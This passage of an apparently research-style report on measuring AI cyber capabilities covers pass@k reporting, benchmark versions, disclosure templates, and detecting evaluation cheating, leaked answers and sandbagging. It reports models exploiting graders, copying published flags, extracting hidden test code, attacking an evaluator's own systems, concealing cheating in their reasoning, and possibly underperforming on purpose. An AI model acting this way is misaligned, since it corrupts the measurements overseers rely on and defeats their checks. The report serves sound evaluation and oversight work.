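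OpenAI also uses a filtered set of capture-the-flag tasks, mostly from the hardest level of a public benchmark. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI makes 16 attempts at each task and records "the pass@12 metric over the best set of rollouts" (a rollout is one attempt). Pass@12 counts a task as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeds. A model that solves every task 10% of the time would score 10% at pass@1 and 72% at pass@12, so a reader who missed the "12" would badly overestimate the model.

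The phrase "best set" is also ambiguous. Suppose a model solves a task once in 16 attempts. If OpenAI picks the most favourable 12 attempts, the task counts as solved. If it averages over every possible set of 12, the task counts as 75% solved, because three quarters of those sets contain the successful attempt. Publishing the number of successes for each task would let readers calculate whichever measure they want.

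The number of attempts also varies between tests. OpenAI reports pass@1 for CVE-Bench and pass@16 for its 15 private cyber ranges. Anthropic uses pass@8 for SCONE-Bench, a set of 405 cryptocurrency programs that real attackers have exploited. OpenAI also changed the setup of its capture-the-flag set between o3 and GPT-5, so scores from before and after the change aren't directly comparable.

The name ExploitBench may now refer to two different sets of tasks. Lee and Brumley built the original from 41 flaws in Chrome's V8 component. The security company MindFort says the version on which GPT-6 Astra scored 100% uses 20 serious flaws across 13 Chrome releases. If that is right, Astra's score isn't comparable with that of Mythos Preview, which achieved full control on 18 of the original 41 flaws, and the original benchmark may still be able to measure progress.

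Scores can also mislead when the tasks are the same. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reproduces an OpenAI table in which Claude Opus 5 scores 22% on ExploitGym, while the benchmark's creators had measured 17% for Mythos Preview. These scores suggest that Opus 5 is better at exploiting flaws, which is hard to reconcile with other evidence. Anthropic puts Opus 5 "substantially behind" Mythos 5 at this skill, and Mythos 5 scored only modestly above Mythos Preview on cyber tests. A longer time limit or a better scaffold might explain the discrepancy, but readers need the settings for both scores to check.

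### What others can do with full runs

ExploitBench's full runs are available on Hugging Face, so Epoch AI could recalculate the scores. These include runs with and without "nudging", in which the software tells a model to continue after it tries to stop. Epoch AI took the better result for each model and flaw, so its scores differed slightly from those on the benchmark's website. This method favours lucky runs, so another researcher might prefer the average, which they can calculate from the full runs without paying to test the models again.

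The release was incomplete. Its results were spread over several versions of a file, and it lacked runs from the April version of Mythos Preview, the model whose exploit skills had caused the most concern. Epoch AI had to use the website's average for each flaw instead.

When testers publish only graphs, other people have to estimate the numbers from them. Epoch AI did this for many of AISI's scores and for a private benchmark from XBOW, a security company. XBOW's graph showed odds, meaning the success rate divided by the failure rate, so Epoch AI also had to convert them to success rates (odds of 4, for example, mean a success rate of 80%). Epoch AI couldn't confirm further details of that test with XBOW. Publishing a small spreadsheet with each graph would avoid the need to estimate and the errors that estimating can introduce.

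Some transcripts contain working exploits and can't be public. Testers can usually still release each attempt's outcome, token count and number of completed steps.

### Trying the same test on new flaws

The table from OpenAI also includes a test of whether the ExploitBench results generalise. It gives scores on a separate set of flaws from June to August 2026:

| Model | ExploitBench | ExploitBench, June–August 2026 |
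|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 11.5% |

The conclusion that Astra is better than Sol holds for the new flaws, and Irregular's FrontierCyber results also support it. But the perfect score doesn't generalise, and it would be wrong to conclude from it that Astra could exploit nearly every serious flaw in V8.

The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, Chrome may have better protections, or the models may have learned about the older flaws in training. The two scores can't show which explanation is right, but together they are much more useful than the 100% alone. A tracking programme could get similar evidence by writing down its rule for choosing tasks and applying it to new flaws every three months.

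### Dropped runs and known mistakes

AISI's tests on Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, show why a report should list exclusions and errors. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth. Counting the stopped run as a failure lowers the success rate from 100% to 92%, which doesn't change the conclusion. Readers can check this because they know how many runs AISI started.

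Excluding a run because the model accidentally shut down the simulated network would hide a failure the model caused. Before they see the results, testers should decide which problems justify excluding a run. They should also report the score with every excluded run counted as a failure.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, but a setup error gave it a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Repeating the test on the same faulty network would probably produce the same result, so it can't show how much the error helped. To find out, AISI would have to correct the network and test the model again. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. If Sol had the same head start, the error can't explain why Astra did better, though it may still make Astra's 12 out of 12 look more impressive than it should.

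AISI put its warning about the disabled safeguards in the abstract of *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). This is a good place for it because many readers won't reach a methods section.

### What Inspect Cyber standardises

Teams that build cyber tests often rewrite the same setup code, each in its own way, which makes their work hard for other teams to understand and rerun. AISI's *Inspect Cyber* describes a free Python package that AISI released to fix this. The package builds on Inspect, AISI's general software for testing AI models.

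Each test has two configuration files, one for the test itself and one for the computers and networks it needs. For the note-keeping website puzzle described earlier, the first file could contain the task text and the second could describe the website's server. Testers can make variants, such as one that names the faulty page and one that doesn't, without copying the whole test. The package also recommends a standard file layout, so that a new team knows where to look.

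Inspect Cyber also encourages testers to verify that each task is solvable. One way is to run a known solution in the finished environment before testing any model. If the solution no longer recovers the flag, a software update may have broken the task, and a model's failure would not be evidence of its ability.

Inspect Cyber makes tests easier to share, but it doesn't make two scores comparable. Testers can still choose different scaffolds, token budgets and graders, and two teams using identical files may test different checkpoints under the same model name. Using the package also doesn't ensure that a company publishes its failed runs. A programme that uses Inspect Cyber should release its configuration files with its results and the exact settings for each run.

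### When a company withdraws a model

Most leading models run on their developers' servers, so outsiders can lose access at any time. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, a page that archives the models' system card, records that access was suspended on 12 June, after a US export-control order. The 319-page system card stayed online, so people could still read about Anthropic's tests, but they couldn't rerun them on either model until the government lifted the order.

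Comparisons were still difficult after Fable 5 returned. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, paddo (2026) recounts that users thought the model had become less capable. An outside testing group took a day to find that its parameters hadn't changed. A filter was passing the hardest tasks to another model, Claude Opus 4.8.

Anthropic had described this kind of switch at launch. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. The share could be far higher on a cyber benchmark, because hacking is one of the topics the safeguards look for. A score labelled "Fable 5" may therefore partly measure Opus 4.8. Testers should record which model answered each request, if the developer provides that information.

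Filters can also affect tests that aren't about hacking. The later models Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical parameters, but paddo reports that Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap to cyber safeguards.

To prepare for a model's withdrawal, a tracking programme should save full transcripts while it has access and test the model side by side with its replacement. It can also rerun a few tasks at the start and end of each round of testing to check whether the hosted model has changed. Even with these steps, an old result can be reproduced after the model is withdrawn only if the developer keeps a copy and lets independent testers use it.

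Open-weight models are useful as a control because anyone can keep a copy. Suppose a programme tests the same open-weight model every three months, with enough attempts that chance has little effect on the score. If the score falls from 40% to 30%, the test setup must have changed. One candidate is Beam, from the AI company Reflection, whose *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes sections on cyber offence and on an independent cyber evaluation by Irregular. Beam has about 501 billion parameters and needs expensive hardware, so a smaller model would be a cheaper control.

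### What the system cards disclose

System cards are the main source for these details. OpenAI's latest is the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. Anthropic's latest covers Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), shows that this card has a separate cyber section. For Google, the table uses the safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, an older model. The table also draws on the companies' other recent publications, because they spread their reporting over several documents.

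| Detail | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 34 of CVE-Bench's 40 applications, a filtered CTF set and 15 private ranges | ExploitBench, ExploitGym, Firefox 147 and the private OSS-Fuzz test | An outside benchmark called "v2" |
| Attempts | Pass@1, pass@12 or pass@16 | Pass@1 on CyScenarioBench, pass@8 on SCONE-Bench | Pass@1 |
| Model version | Scores for older models may come from later versions | One model has two names, depending on its safeguards | Gemini 3 Pro |
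| Outside evidence | Irregular and AISI tested GPT-6 Astra | AISI tested Opus 5 on its ranges | The benchmark came from Irregular |

OpenAI's new card separates the tests that informed its decision about the Critical cyber threshold from "additional informational assessments". This helps readers see which results mattered. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the card's decision that both GPT-6.2 models meet the threshold.

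OpenAI also handles corrections well. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a dated change log, which the company used 19 days after publication to correct medical test scores that had come from a faulty setup. In the same card, OpenAI warns that its scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones tested at launch. That warning is useful, but a version label beside each score would be better, because without one readers can't tell whether a difference between two cards comes from a new test or a new version.

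Anthropic's cards name their main cyber tests, but the list changes. The Opus 5 card, for example, added ExploitGym and CyScenarioBench. Companies need new tests when old ones become saturated, but they should also run the new tests on an older model so that readers can compare results. Anthropic did compare Mythos 5.1 with Opus 5 on several of the same tests in its card of 1 September. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the two names refer to the same underlying model, so a company reporting a cyber score needs to state which safeguards were on. According to noze, OpenAI does state that GPT-6 Astra's highest cyber scores came from tests without the public version's safeguards.

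Epoch AI identified the benchmark Google calls "v2" as Irregular's CyScenarioBench. Comparison would have been easier if Google had used that name. Irregular confirmed to Epoch AI that different developers' scores on the benchmark are comparable, so readers can compare Gemini 3 Pro's 0% with 16.6% for Opus 4.8, 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 36.7% for Mythos 5. Readers can therefore use an outside benchmark to compare companies' models even when its tasks are private, but they have to trust Irregular's account of the test conditions.

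Other teams can't reproduce results from OpenAI's private ranges or Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test without help from the company that ran them. Results from public tests are easier to reproduce. According to Anthropic, security researchers from all three companies contributed to ExploitGym. The companies could agree on one time limit, scaffold and scoring rule for it, and report their scores under those conditions as well as their best results under any conditions.

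### A one-page disclosure template

Testers can publish the following page with each result. The example entries are invented. If a detail has to stay secret, the tester should write "withheld" and give the reason, because readers can't interpret a blank entry.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and decision | Model X can complete attacks on a simulated office network. This informs the choice of early-access partners. |
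| Model | Model X, checkpoint 0412, hosted by its developer; tested 3–9 May |
| Tasks | Office Range, version 2.1; one range, 24 steps; nothing left out |
| Environment | Image hash published; no internet access; a known solution worked on 2 May |
| Scaffold | Version 1.8; code and prompts published |
| Budget | 50 million tokens or 12 hours per attempt, whichever runs out first |
| Attempts | 20, chosen before testing; each starts with a clean copy of the network |
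| Filters | Misuse filters off; no refusals; no requests passed to another model |
| Grader | Automatic check of each step; code published; staff reviewed all successes |
| Result | 12 of 19 valid attempts completed (63%; 95% Wilson interval 41–81%) |
| Exclusions | One attempt, because of a power cut; 12 of 20 (60%) if it counts as a failure |
| Data for each attempt | Steps completed, tokens, time, cost and outcome, in a spreadsheet |
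| Transcripts | Published, except for working exploits; independent testers can request the rest |
| Known problems | The network has no active defenders; one server was slower than planned |
| Repeat by the same team | Ten more attempts in June: 6 completed |
| Reproduction by another team | Not yet attempted; the developer will keep the checkpoint available until May next year |
| New tasks | A second range built by the same rules: 4 of 10 completed |
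| Corrections | 14 May: corrected the token count for attempt 7; no change to the result |

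## Catching cheating, leaked answers and selective reporting

A tester can publish every setting and still report a misleading score. The model may have got the flag without doing the hacking, or it may have seen the solution in training. The developer may also have published only its best results. Transcripts can reveal cheating during the test, but they are much less useful for detecting answers the model learned beforehand, and they can't reveal results that nobody published.

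### How models cheat

Hamin and Edelman, of the US testing centre CAISI, say that a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built the task. This definition applies regardless of the model's motives or whether anyone told it the rules. If a model was supposed to break into a website but copied the flag from someone's blog, its success is not evidence of hacking skill.

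In 2025 CAISI searched its old test logs for successes of this kind and found them in at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs. In one of CAISI's examples, GPT-5 downloaded a published walkthrough and searched it for text in the flag's format. Only GPT-5 (three times) and OpenAI's o3 (once) succeeded in this way.

The figure was at least 4.8% on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where the models exploited flaws in the grader. One task called for a carefully built request that would trap a server in an endless loop, but the grader checked only whether the server had stopped responding. GPT-4o overwhelmed the server with random data instead. Several models found loopholes in the same few of the 15 tasks, so the 4.8% reflects those tasks at least as much as the models.

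AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that all five models tested on its cyber tasks tried to cheat. AISI counted attempts whether or not they worked. GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Each model had 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The gap between GPT-5.4, with attempts in 67 runs, and Mythos Preview, with attempts in 37, is too large to attribute to chance if the runs were independent. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol are too close to rank.

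These rates are lower limits, because the AI monitor that did the labelling may have missed some cases. They also don't measure how much cheating inflated any score. AISI's staff review transcripts by hand before publishing a capability result. AISI knows of no successful cheating in its published figures, but it can't rule out cases its reviewers missed.

Asking a model whether it cheated is a poor check. The models in AISI's study didn't reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The reasoning that a model writes while it works isn't much better. Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the relevant action in 87% of its cheating cases, and in 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases the reasoning gave no sign of anything unauthorised. Sometimes a model considered whether an action would break the rules and then took it anyway. Reviewers therefore have to look at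 the commands a model ran.

Broken tasks can make cheating worse. In one AISI test, a configuration mistake made the task impossible. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own test systems, which set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have worked against a less secure setup. Mistaken instructions also played a part in the July incident on AISI's cyber ranges.

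### Why estimates run from 0.3% to 37%

Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, found far more cheating on Cybench than CAISI had. They gave 22 models one attempt at each of 23 medium-difficulty puzzles, with web search and no rule against looking up answers. All but one of the models tried to cheat, and 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved cheating.

Part of the gap arises because CAISI divided by all its logs, including failures. Dividing the 78 passes by all 506 attempts gives 15%, which is still about fifty times CAISI's figure. Kouremetis and colleagues also tested newer models, gave them search tools and used a wider definition of cheating, which included any search for a puzzle's published solution, even if it found nothing useful.

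Models cheated much less when given stricter instructions. With a short instruction to solve the puzzle legitimately, 30 of 204 passes involved cheating. With a longer one that listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure, 11 of 185 did. Even then, eight models passed at least once by cheating. Web searches for solutions fell by about 85%, but searches of the test machine rose from 15 cases to 20. Instructions are easy to add, but testers still have to block access to the answers.

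Testers shouldn't measure a model's ability by just subtracting its cheated passes, because models in the same experiment often cheated on puzzles they could solve. Without any instruction, GPT-5.4 passed 10 puzzles but solved only 2 of them honestly, and Kouremetis and colleagues describe its score as inflated fivefold. With the short instruction, it passed 11 and solved 9 of them honestly, so the original 10 was about right as a measure of its ability. Claude Opus 4.8 went from 8 honest solutions to 20 with the instruction.

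Without an instruction, the models passed 41.5% of the puzzles on average and solved 26.1% honestly. With the short instruction, the honest rate rose to 36.0%. If that is closer to the models' real ability, cheating had inflated the average pass rate by 5 or 6 percentage points, not 15. The estimate is rough because each model tried each puzzle once per instruction, and luck could change a score by about four puzzles.

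Opus 4.8 solved 14 puzzles honestly under the stricter instruction, six fewer than under the short one. Among 22 models, one drop of that size could be chance, but the threat of automatic failure might also make a model avoid legitimate moves. A programme should try its instructions on a few models before adopting them.

Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, looked for evidence of hacking rather than evidence of cheating. AI judges read the transcripts of 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 puzzles from four benchmarks to find where the flag first appeared and whether the model had exploited anything before that. The transcripts contained evidence of hacking for only 62–87% of the recovered flags, depending on the benchmark. Security researchers who rechecked a sample of 92 attempts mostly agreed with the judges.

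A model that gets the flag without an exploit hasn't necessarily done anything wrong, because the puzzle's builder may have left the flag where any visitor could read it. The score is still misleading, but the builder can fix the problem by moving the flag.

When Milner and colleagues counted only the supported flags, every model's score fell by 17–23% and the ranking changed, though six models are too few to say much about rankings. Their more useful finding for testers is that there was no quick substitute for reading the whole transcript. A simple keyword search on the command that revealed the flag marked 28% of the supported flags and 29% of the unsupported ones as suspicious. It could not tell them apart because the same command can be honest analysis in one puzzle and a shortcut in another.

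### When the result depends on how cheating counts

METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software engineering tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in another it used its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the hidden tests.

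METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheated attempts | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

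A model's measured success rate depends on how its cheated attempts are counted. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks. Without cheating, it solves three and fails two, and it cheats on the other five. Counting the cheated attempts as failures gives a 30% success rate, which is right only if the model couldn't have solved any of those five tasks without cheating. Counting them as successes gives 80%, which is right only if it could have solved them all. Discarding them gives 60%, which is right only if the model cheats equally often on tasks it can and can't solve. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, 60% is too high. In METR's case, discarding cheated attempts also left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most to the estimate.

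METR normally counts cheated attempts as failures. This stops a model from gaining by cheating, but the resulting figure of 11.3 hours could be dangerously low as a basis for choosing safeguards. The best remedy is to close the loophole and rerun the affected tasks. If there's no time for that, the tester should publish all three figures, as METR did.

METR based its conclusion on other evidence. Results that OpenAI had shared from other benchmarks, together with the long-term trend, suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. However, a confidentiality agreement limited METR's independence by requiring OpenAI's approval before publication. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

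METR noted that it might become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour, because they might have learned to hide it. A programme that tracks cheating over time should therefore keep testing its monitor on transcripts in which people have already found cheating. AISI tested its monitor this way to estimate how much it missed.

### Closing the loopholes

CVE-Bench's builders searched the benchmark for faults. Zhu, Kellermann and Kang describe two main repairs in *CVE-Bench v2.0*.

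Some tasks require the model to make a web application contact a forbidden server. The old grader checked only whether anything had contacted the server. An agent based on GPT-4o kept succeeding at a task that should have been hard for it, and the builders found that it was contacting the server directly. The server now accepts connections only from the web application. The fix affected three tasks and lowered agents' success rates by up to 10%.

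Other tasks involve SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a request so that the application's database runs them. The old grader searched the database's logs for a command that makes the database pause. A model could pass by getting that command into the logs even if the database never ran it. The model now has to extract data from a particular column, which it can't do unless the attack works. This repair affected nine tasks, and success rates fell by up to 32.5%.

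Zhu and colleagues also fixed tasks that counted a failed login as a success and one that let anyone open the administrator's page without a password. They found many of these problems with a checklist from *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025), which reports that another benchmark gave credit for empty answers. The next release, v2.1, stopped counting a file upload as a successful attack and required the model to run its own code, according to *CyberEvolver* (2026).

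Scores from old benchmark versions are still cited after such repairs. *CyberEvolver* lists a 90% score on CVE-Bench from OpenAI's February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had used v1.0, although v2.0 was available by November 2025. The two main repairs affected at most 12 tasks. If all 12 were among the 34 that OpenAI ran, and the model had passed every one through a loophole, its score would fall from 90% to about 55%. The true correction is probably smaller, but readers can't calculate it from the published score. OpenAI could have avoided this uncertainty by running both versions once.

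Repairing a grader removes only the loopholes that somebody has found. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, argue that security tests are especially vulnerable to cheating because a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software will also be good at finding them in the test. They suggest having an AI agent try to cheat on the test. If it fails after spending, say, $10,000, and honest solutions cost much less, the scores are more likely to reflect skill. They also recommend canaries, which are random hidden values that an honest solver would have no reason to read. If one appears in a model's output, the model has read data it shouldn't have.

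Evaluators have to check the transcripts after a test, but there are usually too many for people to read without help from AI. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system of several AI reviewers. Each reviewer gets the transcript, the score, the intended solution and a list of known tricks, and reports any cheating it finds with a confidence from 1 to 10 and the relevant message numbers. CAISI's published counts include only cases with an average confidence of at least 5, and staff checked every case in which the cheating succeeded.

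Without the intended solution, the reviewers often mistook an honest route to a flag for a shortcut. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much, since people can discard false alarms but can't recover a case that no reviewer flagged. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that reading transcripts also reveals faults that lower scores, such as refusals and broken tools.

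CAISI also rewrote its CVE-Bench instructions. The old ones banned models from looking up any further information on the flaw, although a real researcher would download the program's source code. The new ones allow the source code, ban published exploits and analyses, and warn that crashing the server by other means will count as a failure. On cyber tests, CAISI now lets models install software and visit a list of approved websites, but blocks the rest of the internet.

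### Answers that leaked before the test

Blocking internet access doesn't stop a model from using solutions it saw in training. Most public puzzles come from past competitions, and players often publish explanations of their solutions afterwards.

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash on NYU CTF Bench, which contains competition puzzles from 2017 to 2023, and on five live competitions. The success rate was 14.4% on the old puzzles and 6.3% on the live ones. Leaked solutions may explain the gap, but the live puzzles may also have been harder, and the comparison can't separate the two. GPT-6 Astra's lower score on newer ExploitBench flaws is ambiguous for the same reason.

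Lee and colleagues then told two of the models not to use any knowledge of the puzzles from training. The models' combined success rate fell from 13.6% (49 of 360 puzzles) to 9.7% (35 of 360). The researchers take this as a sign that much of the original success came from remembered solutions, but the evidence is weak. In a simple comparison, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten, and there's little reason to think a model can stop using part of its memory on request. The instruction may also have discouraged the models from using general knowledge that any human player would use.

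Direct recall of flags seems to be rare. Milner and colleagues profiled 1,056 recovered flags and found nine that the model had memorised in training. This count could miss cases where a model had memorised how to solve a puzzle but not its flag, because the model would then carry out a genuine exploit and nothing in the transcript would look like cheating.

Looking up answers during the test is easier to measure. When Lee and colleagues added web search to an agent, its success rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. They found 71 attempts to cheat, most of which copied the flag directly. In one, the agent installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained all the flags. Scale AI, cited in CAISI's *Background* to its study, similarly found that blocking access to Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, lowered scores by about 15%. According to The Decoder, the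 OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 were also looking for a benchmark solution.

Testers have several remedies, each with a drawback:

- **Live competitions.** Nobody has published the answers yet. Lee and colleagues' software lets several agents compete through one account without seeing each other's progress, and sends only the first correct flag for each puzzle to the organisers, so that the agents don't distort the human rankings. But the puzzles become public within days, and next month's may be easier or harder, so the scores don't form a reliable trend.
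- **Flaws that aren't public.** Testers can use undisclosed flaws, which don't stay secret for long, or add new ones to existing software, as in CWE-bench. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also had AI judges and human reviewers check that the benchmark's graders reject memorised fixes.
- **Targets that change.** *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) has models attack known flaws in operating systems, but picks a new target each time, such as eight bytes at a random place in memory. An exploit copied from the internet can't supply the right answer unless the model adapts it. It can still show the model where the flaw is.
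- **Lookup checks.** Zhang and colleagues searched 124 successful runs on MobileCybench, their test on Android apps, for signs that the model had looked up a published description of the flaw. They found four, all on the same app. In another 15 successful runs, models without the source code tried to find it online, and the network restrictions blocked them every time.

A lookup check can't detect memorised solutions. The natural way to detect them is to compare a model's results on flaws published before and after the end of its training data, but there are often too few recent flaws. The kernel study had only three, and it couldn't classify any flaws for Kimi K2.5 because there was no official date for the end of that model's training data. Developers could help by always publishing this date.

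*Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes five kinds of contamination and argues that a private test set prevents only one. Outside coders who tried to apply its categories to published documents often disagreed, so the number five is open to question. The paper also points out that contamination can happen during a run. A benchmark's builders therefore can't permanently certify it as clean, and whoever publishes a score has to check the runs behind it.

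### Choosing which results to publish

Developers decide which tests to run and which scores to publish. There is good evidence that these choices affect how capable their models appear, though nobody can prove what a company intended.

Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed the system cards or technical reports of the seven companies whose models they had tested. Four of the companies evaluated cyber capability, but none of those four reported checking the results for cheating. Anthropic excluded cheated attempts from the software engineering scores in its Opus 4.7 system card but didn't describe the same check for the cyber scores, where it would have been just as useful.

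CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, shows how much the choice of tests can matter. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, the model was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out about two months earlier. On its own tests in April 2026, CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, then about eight months old. These are the scores from CAISI's tests, with the three mathematics contests averaged:

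| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
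| Three mathematics contests | 96% | 94% | 98% |

Brand and Lambert (2026) object in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* that the first three tests account for the large gap. The table supports their objection, as DeepSeek trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on those three and is roughly level with it on most of the others.

Each of the three benchmarks has a weakness. PortBench is private, so outsiders can't check whether its tasks are sound. ARC-AGI-2's tasks aren't public either, and CAISI scored them differently from the official leaderboard. On the hacking puzzles, CAISI ran DeepSeek on only a subset and estimated the full score with a statistical model. Brand and Lambert also argue that CAISI's simple scaffold underestimates models that developers have trained to work with particular coding tools. They cite Epoch AI's index, on which the gap between open and closed models has been three to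 seven months since early 2025.

CAISI has a reasonable defence. It chose its tests before seeing the results, so it couldn't have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly. It also reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a faulty setup. That check is limited because GPQA-Diamond consists of questions and answers, and a model can do well on it even if the scaffold for longer tasks suits it badly. But the disputed tests also leave the most room for models to differ. On the mathematics contests, where all the models score above 90%, a model eight months behind could look as capable as the others.

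DeepSeek's selection probably made its model look better than it is. The size of the real gap is less certain, and neither the two-month nor the eight-month figure measures hacking ability. CAISI's overall figure weights five subjects equally, and its cyber evidence is one partly estimated score. Defenders therefore may not have the full eight months before open-weight models catch up.

CAISI could narrow the dispute by recalculating the gap with each contested test left out in turn, and by letting outsiders inspect a sample of PortBench. CAISI's own guidance on cheating recommends sharing a representative subset of tasks and keeping the rest private.

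### Training for the test and hiding ability

A developer could also train a model on a test's format, or on very similar tasks. Abdelnabi and colleagues call this "bench-maxxing", and hypothesise that a model could gain just from learning how capture-the-flag puzzles usually work. Milner and colleagues cite the CTF-Dojo project, whose builders trained agents on 486 successful puzzle attempts and raised their scores by up to 11.6 percentage points. So training on puzzles does improve puzzle scores, though some of the gain may be real skill. Leading developers may be suspected of training towards particular cyber benchmarks, but there is no record of it. Tests in an unfamiliar format would help to find out, because a model should keep most of its advantage on them if it has learned hacking, but lose it if it has learned only the format.

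A model can also score too low. A developer whose model is close to a safety threshold has a reason to test it half-heartedly, with a small token budget or a poor scaffold. The model itself might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that a model which recognises a test and hides its ability could reach the public without the safeguards it needs.

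Deliberate underperformance on cyber tests, known as sandbagging, is a concern but has not been documented so far. AISI searched its past test runs, across many models and tasks, and found no evidence of it. It did find models that seemed to know they were being tested, and some that avoided a task without openly refusing it. AISI looked only for overt signs, and its detection methods worked less well on a larger model and a harder task, so skilful sandbagging might have escaped notice.

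Testers can look for hidden ability by giving a model extra training. In an AISI exercise, a team tried to identify models built to underperform by training them on a few examples of successful work. A model that lacks a skill should improve slowly, while one that is hiding it may improve suddenly. Training on a related set of tasks exposed some of the underperforming models. Outside testers can use this method only with an open-weight model or the developer's help. Otherwise, they can compare skills that normally rise together and investigate further if, for example, a model writes excellent code but fails at simple exploits.

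## Turning scores into a trend over time

Even an accurate score describes one model at one moment. Planners also need to know how fast models are improving, which is hard to measure in percentages because no score can pass 100%, and going from 85% to 95% may take much more progress than going from 50% to 60%. Testers therefore convert scores to a scale without a ceiling. Some express a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. Others estimate an ability score based on which tasks each model solves.

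### From expert times to a time horizon

METR developed the task-length method for software engineering, and Peters (2025), in *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity*, applied it to hacking. Security experts first do the tasks against the clock, which gives each task a length *t*. Testers then run a model on all the tasks and fit a curve that relates its success rate *p* to the length of the task:

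*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b* · log₂(*h*/*t*)))

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The slope *b* sets how quickly the success rate falls each time the task length doubles. The formula uses the logarithm of length because doubling a five-minute task is more like doubling a five-hour task than like adding five minutes to it.

To find the 80% horizon, set *p* to 0.8. The odds of success are then 4 to 1, so *b* · log₂(*h*/*t*) must equal ln 4, or about 1.39. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 3.2 hours and a slope of 0.7. The 80% horizon is 1.39 / 0.7 = 1.98 doublings shorter, which is 192 minutes divided by 3.95, or about 49 minutes. The whole curve for this model looks like this:

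| Expert time | 12 min | 24 min | 48 min | 96 min | 3.2 h | 6.4 h | 12.8 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 94% | 89% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

The slope matters a lot to anyone who needs reliability. With the same 50% horizon, a slope of 1.4 would give an 80% horizon of 97 minutes, and a slope of 0.35 would give one of 12 minutes. A headline horizon is therefore nearly meaningless without its success rate.

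A time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take experts, and the model may finish them much faster. For example, AISI interprets one of its results to mean that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in AISI's suite.

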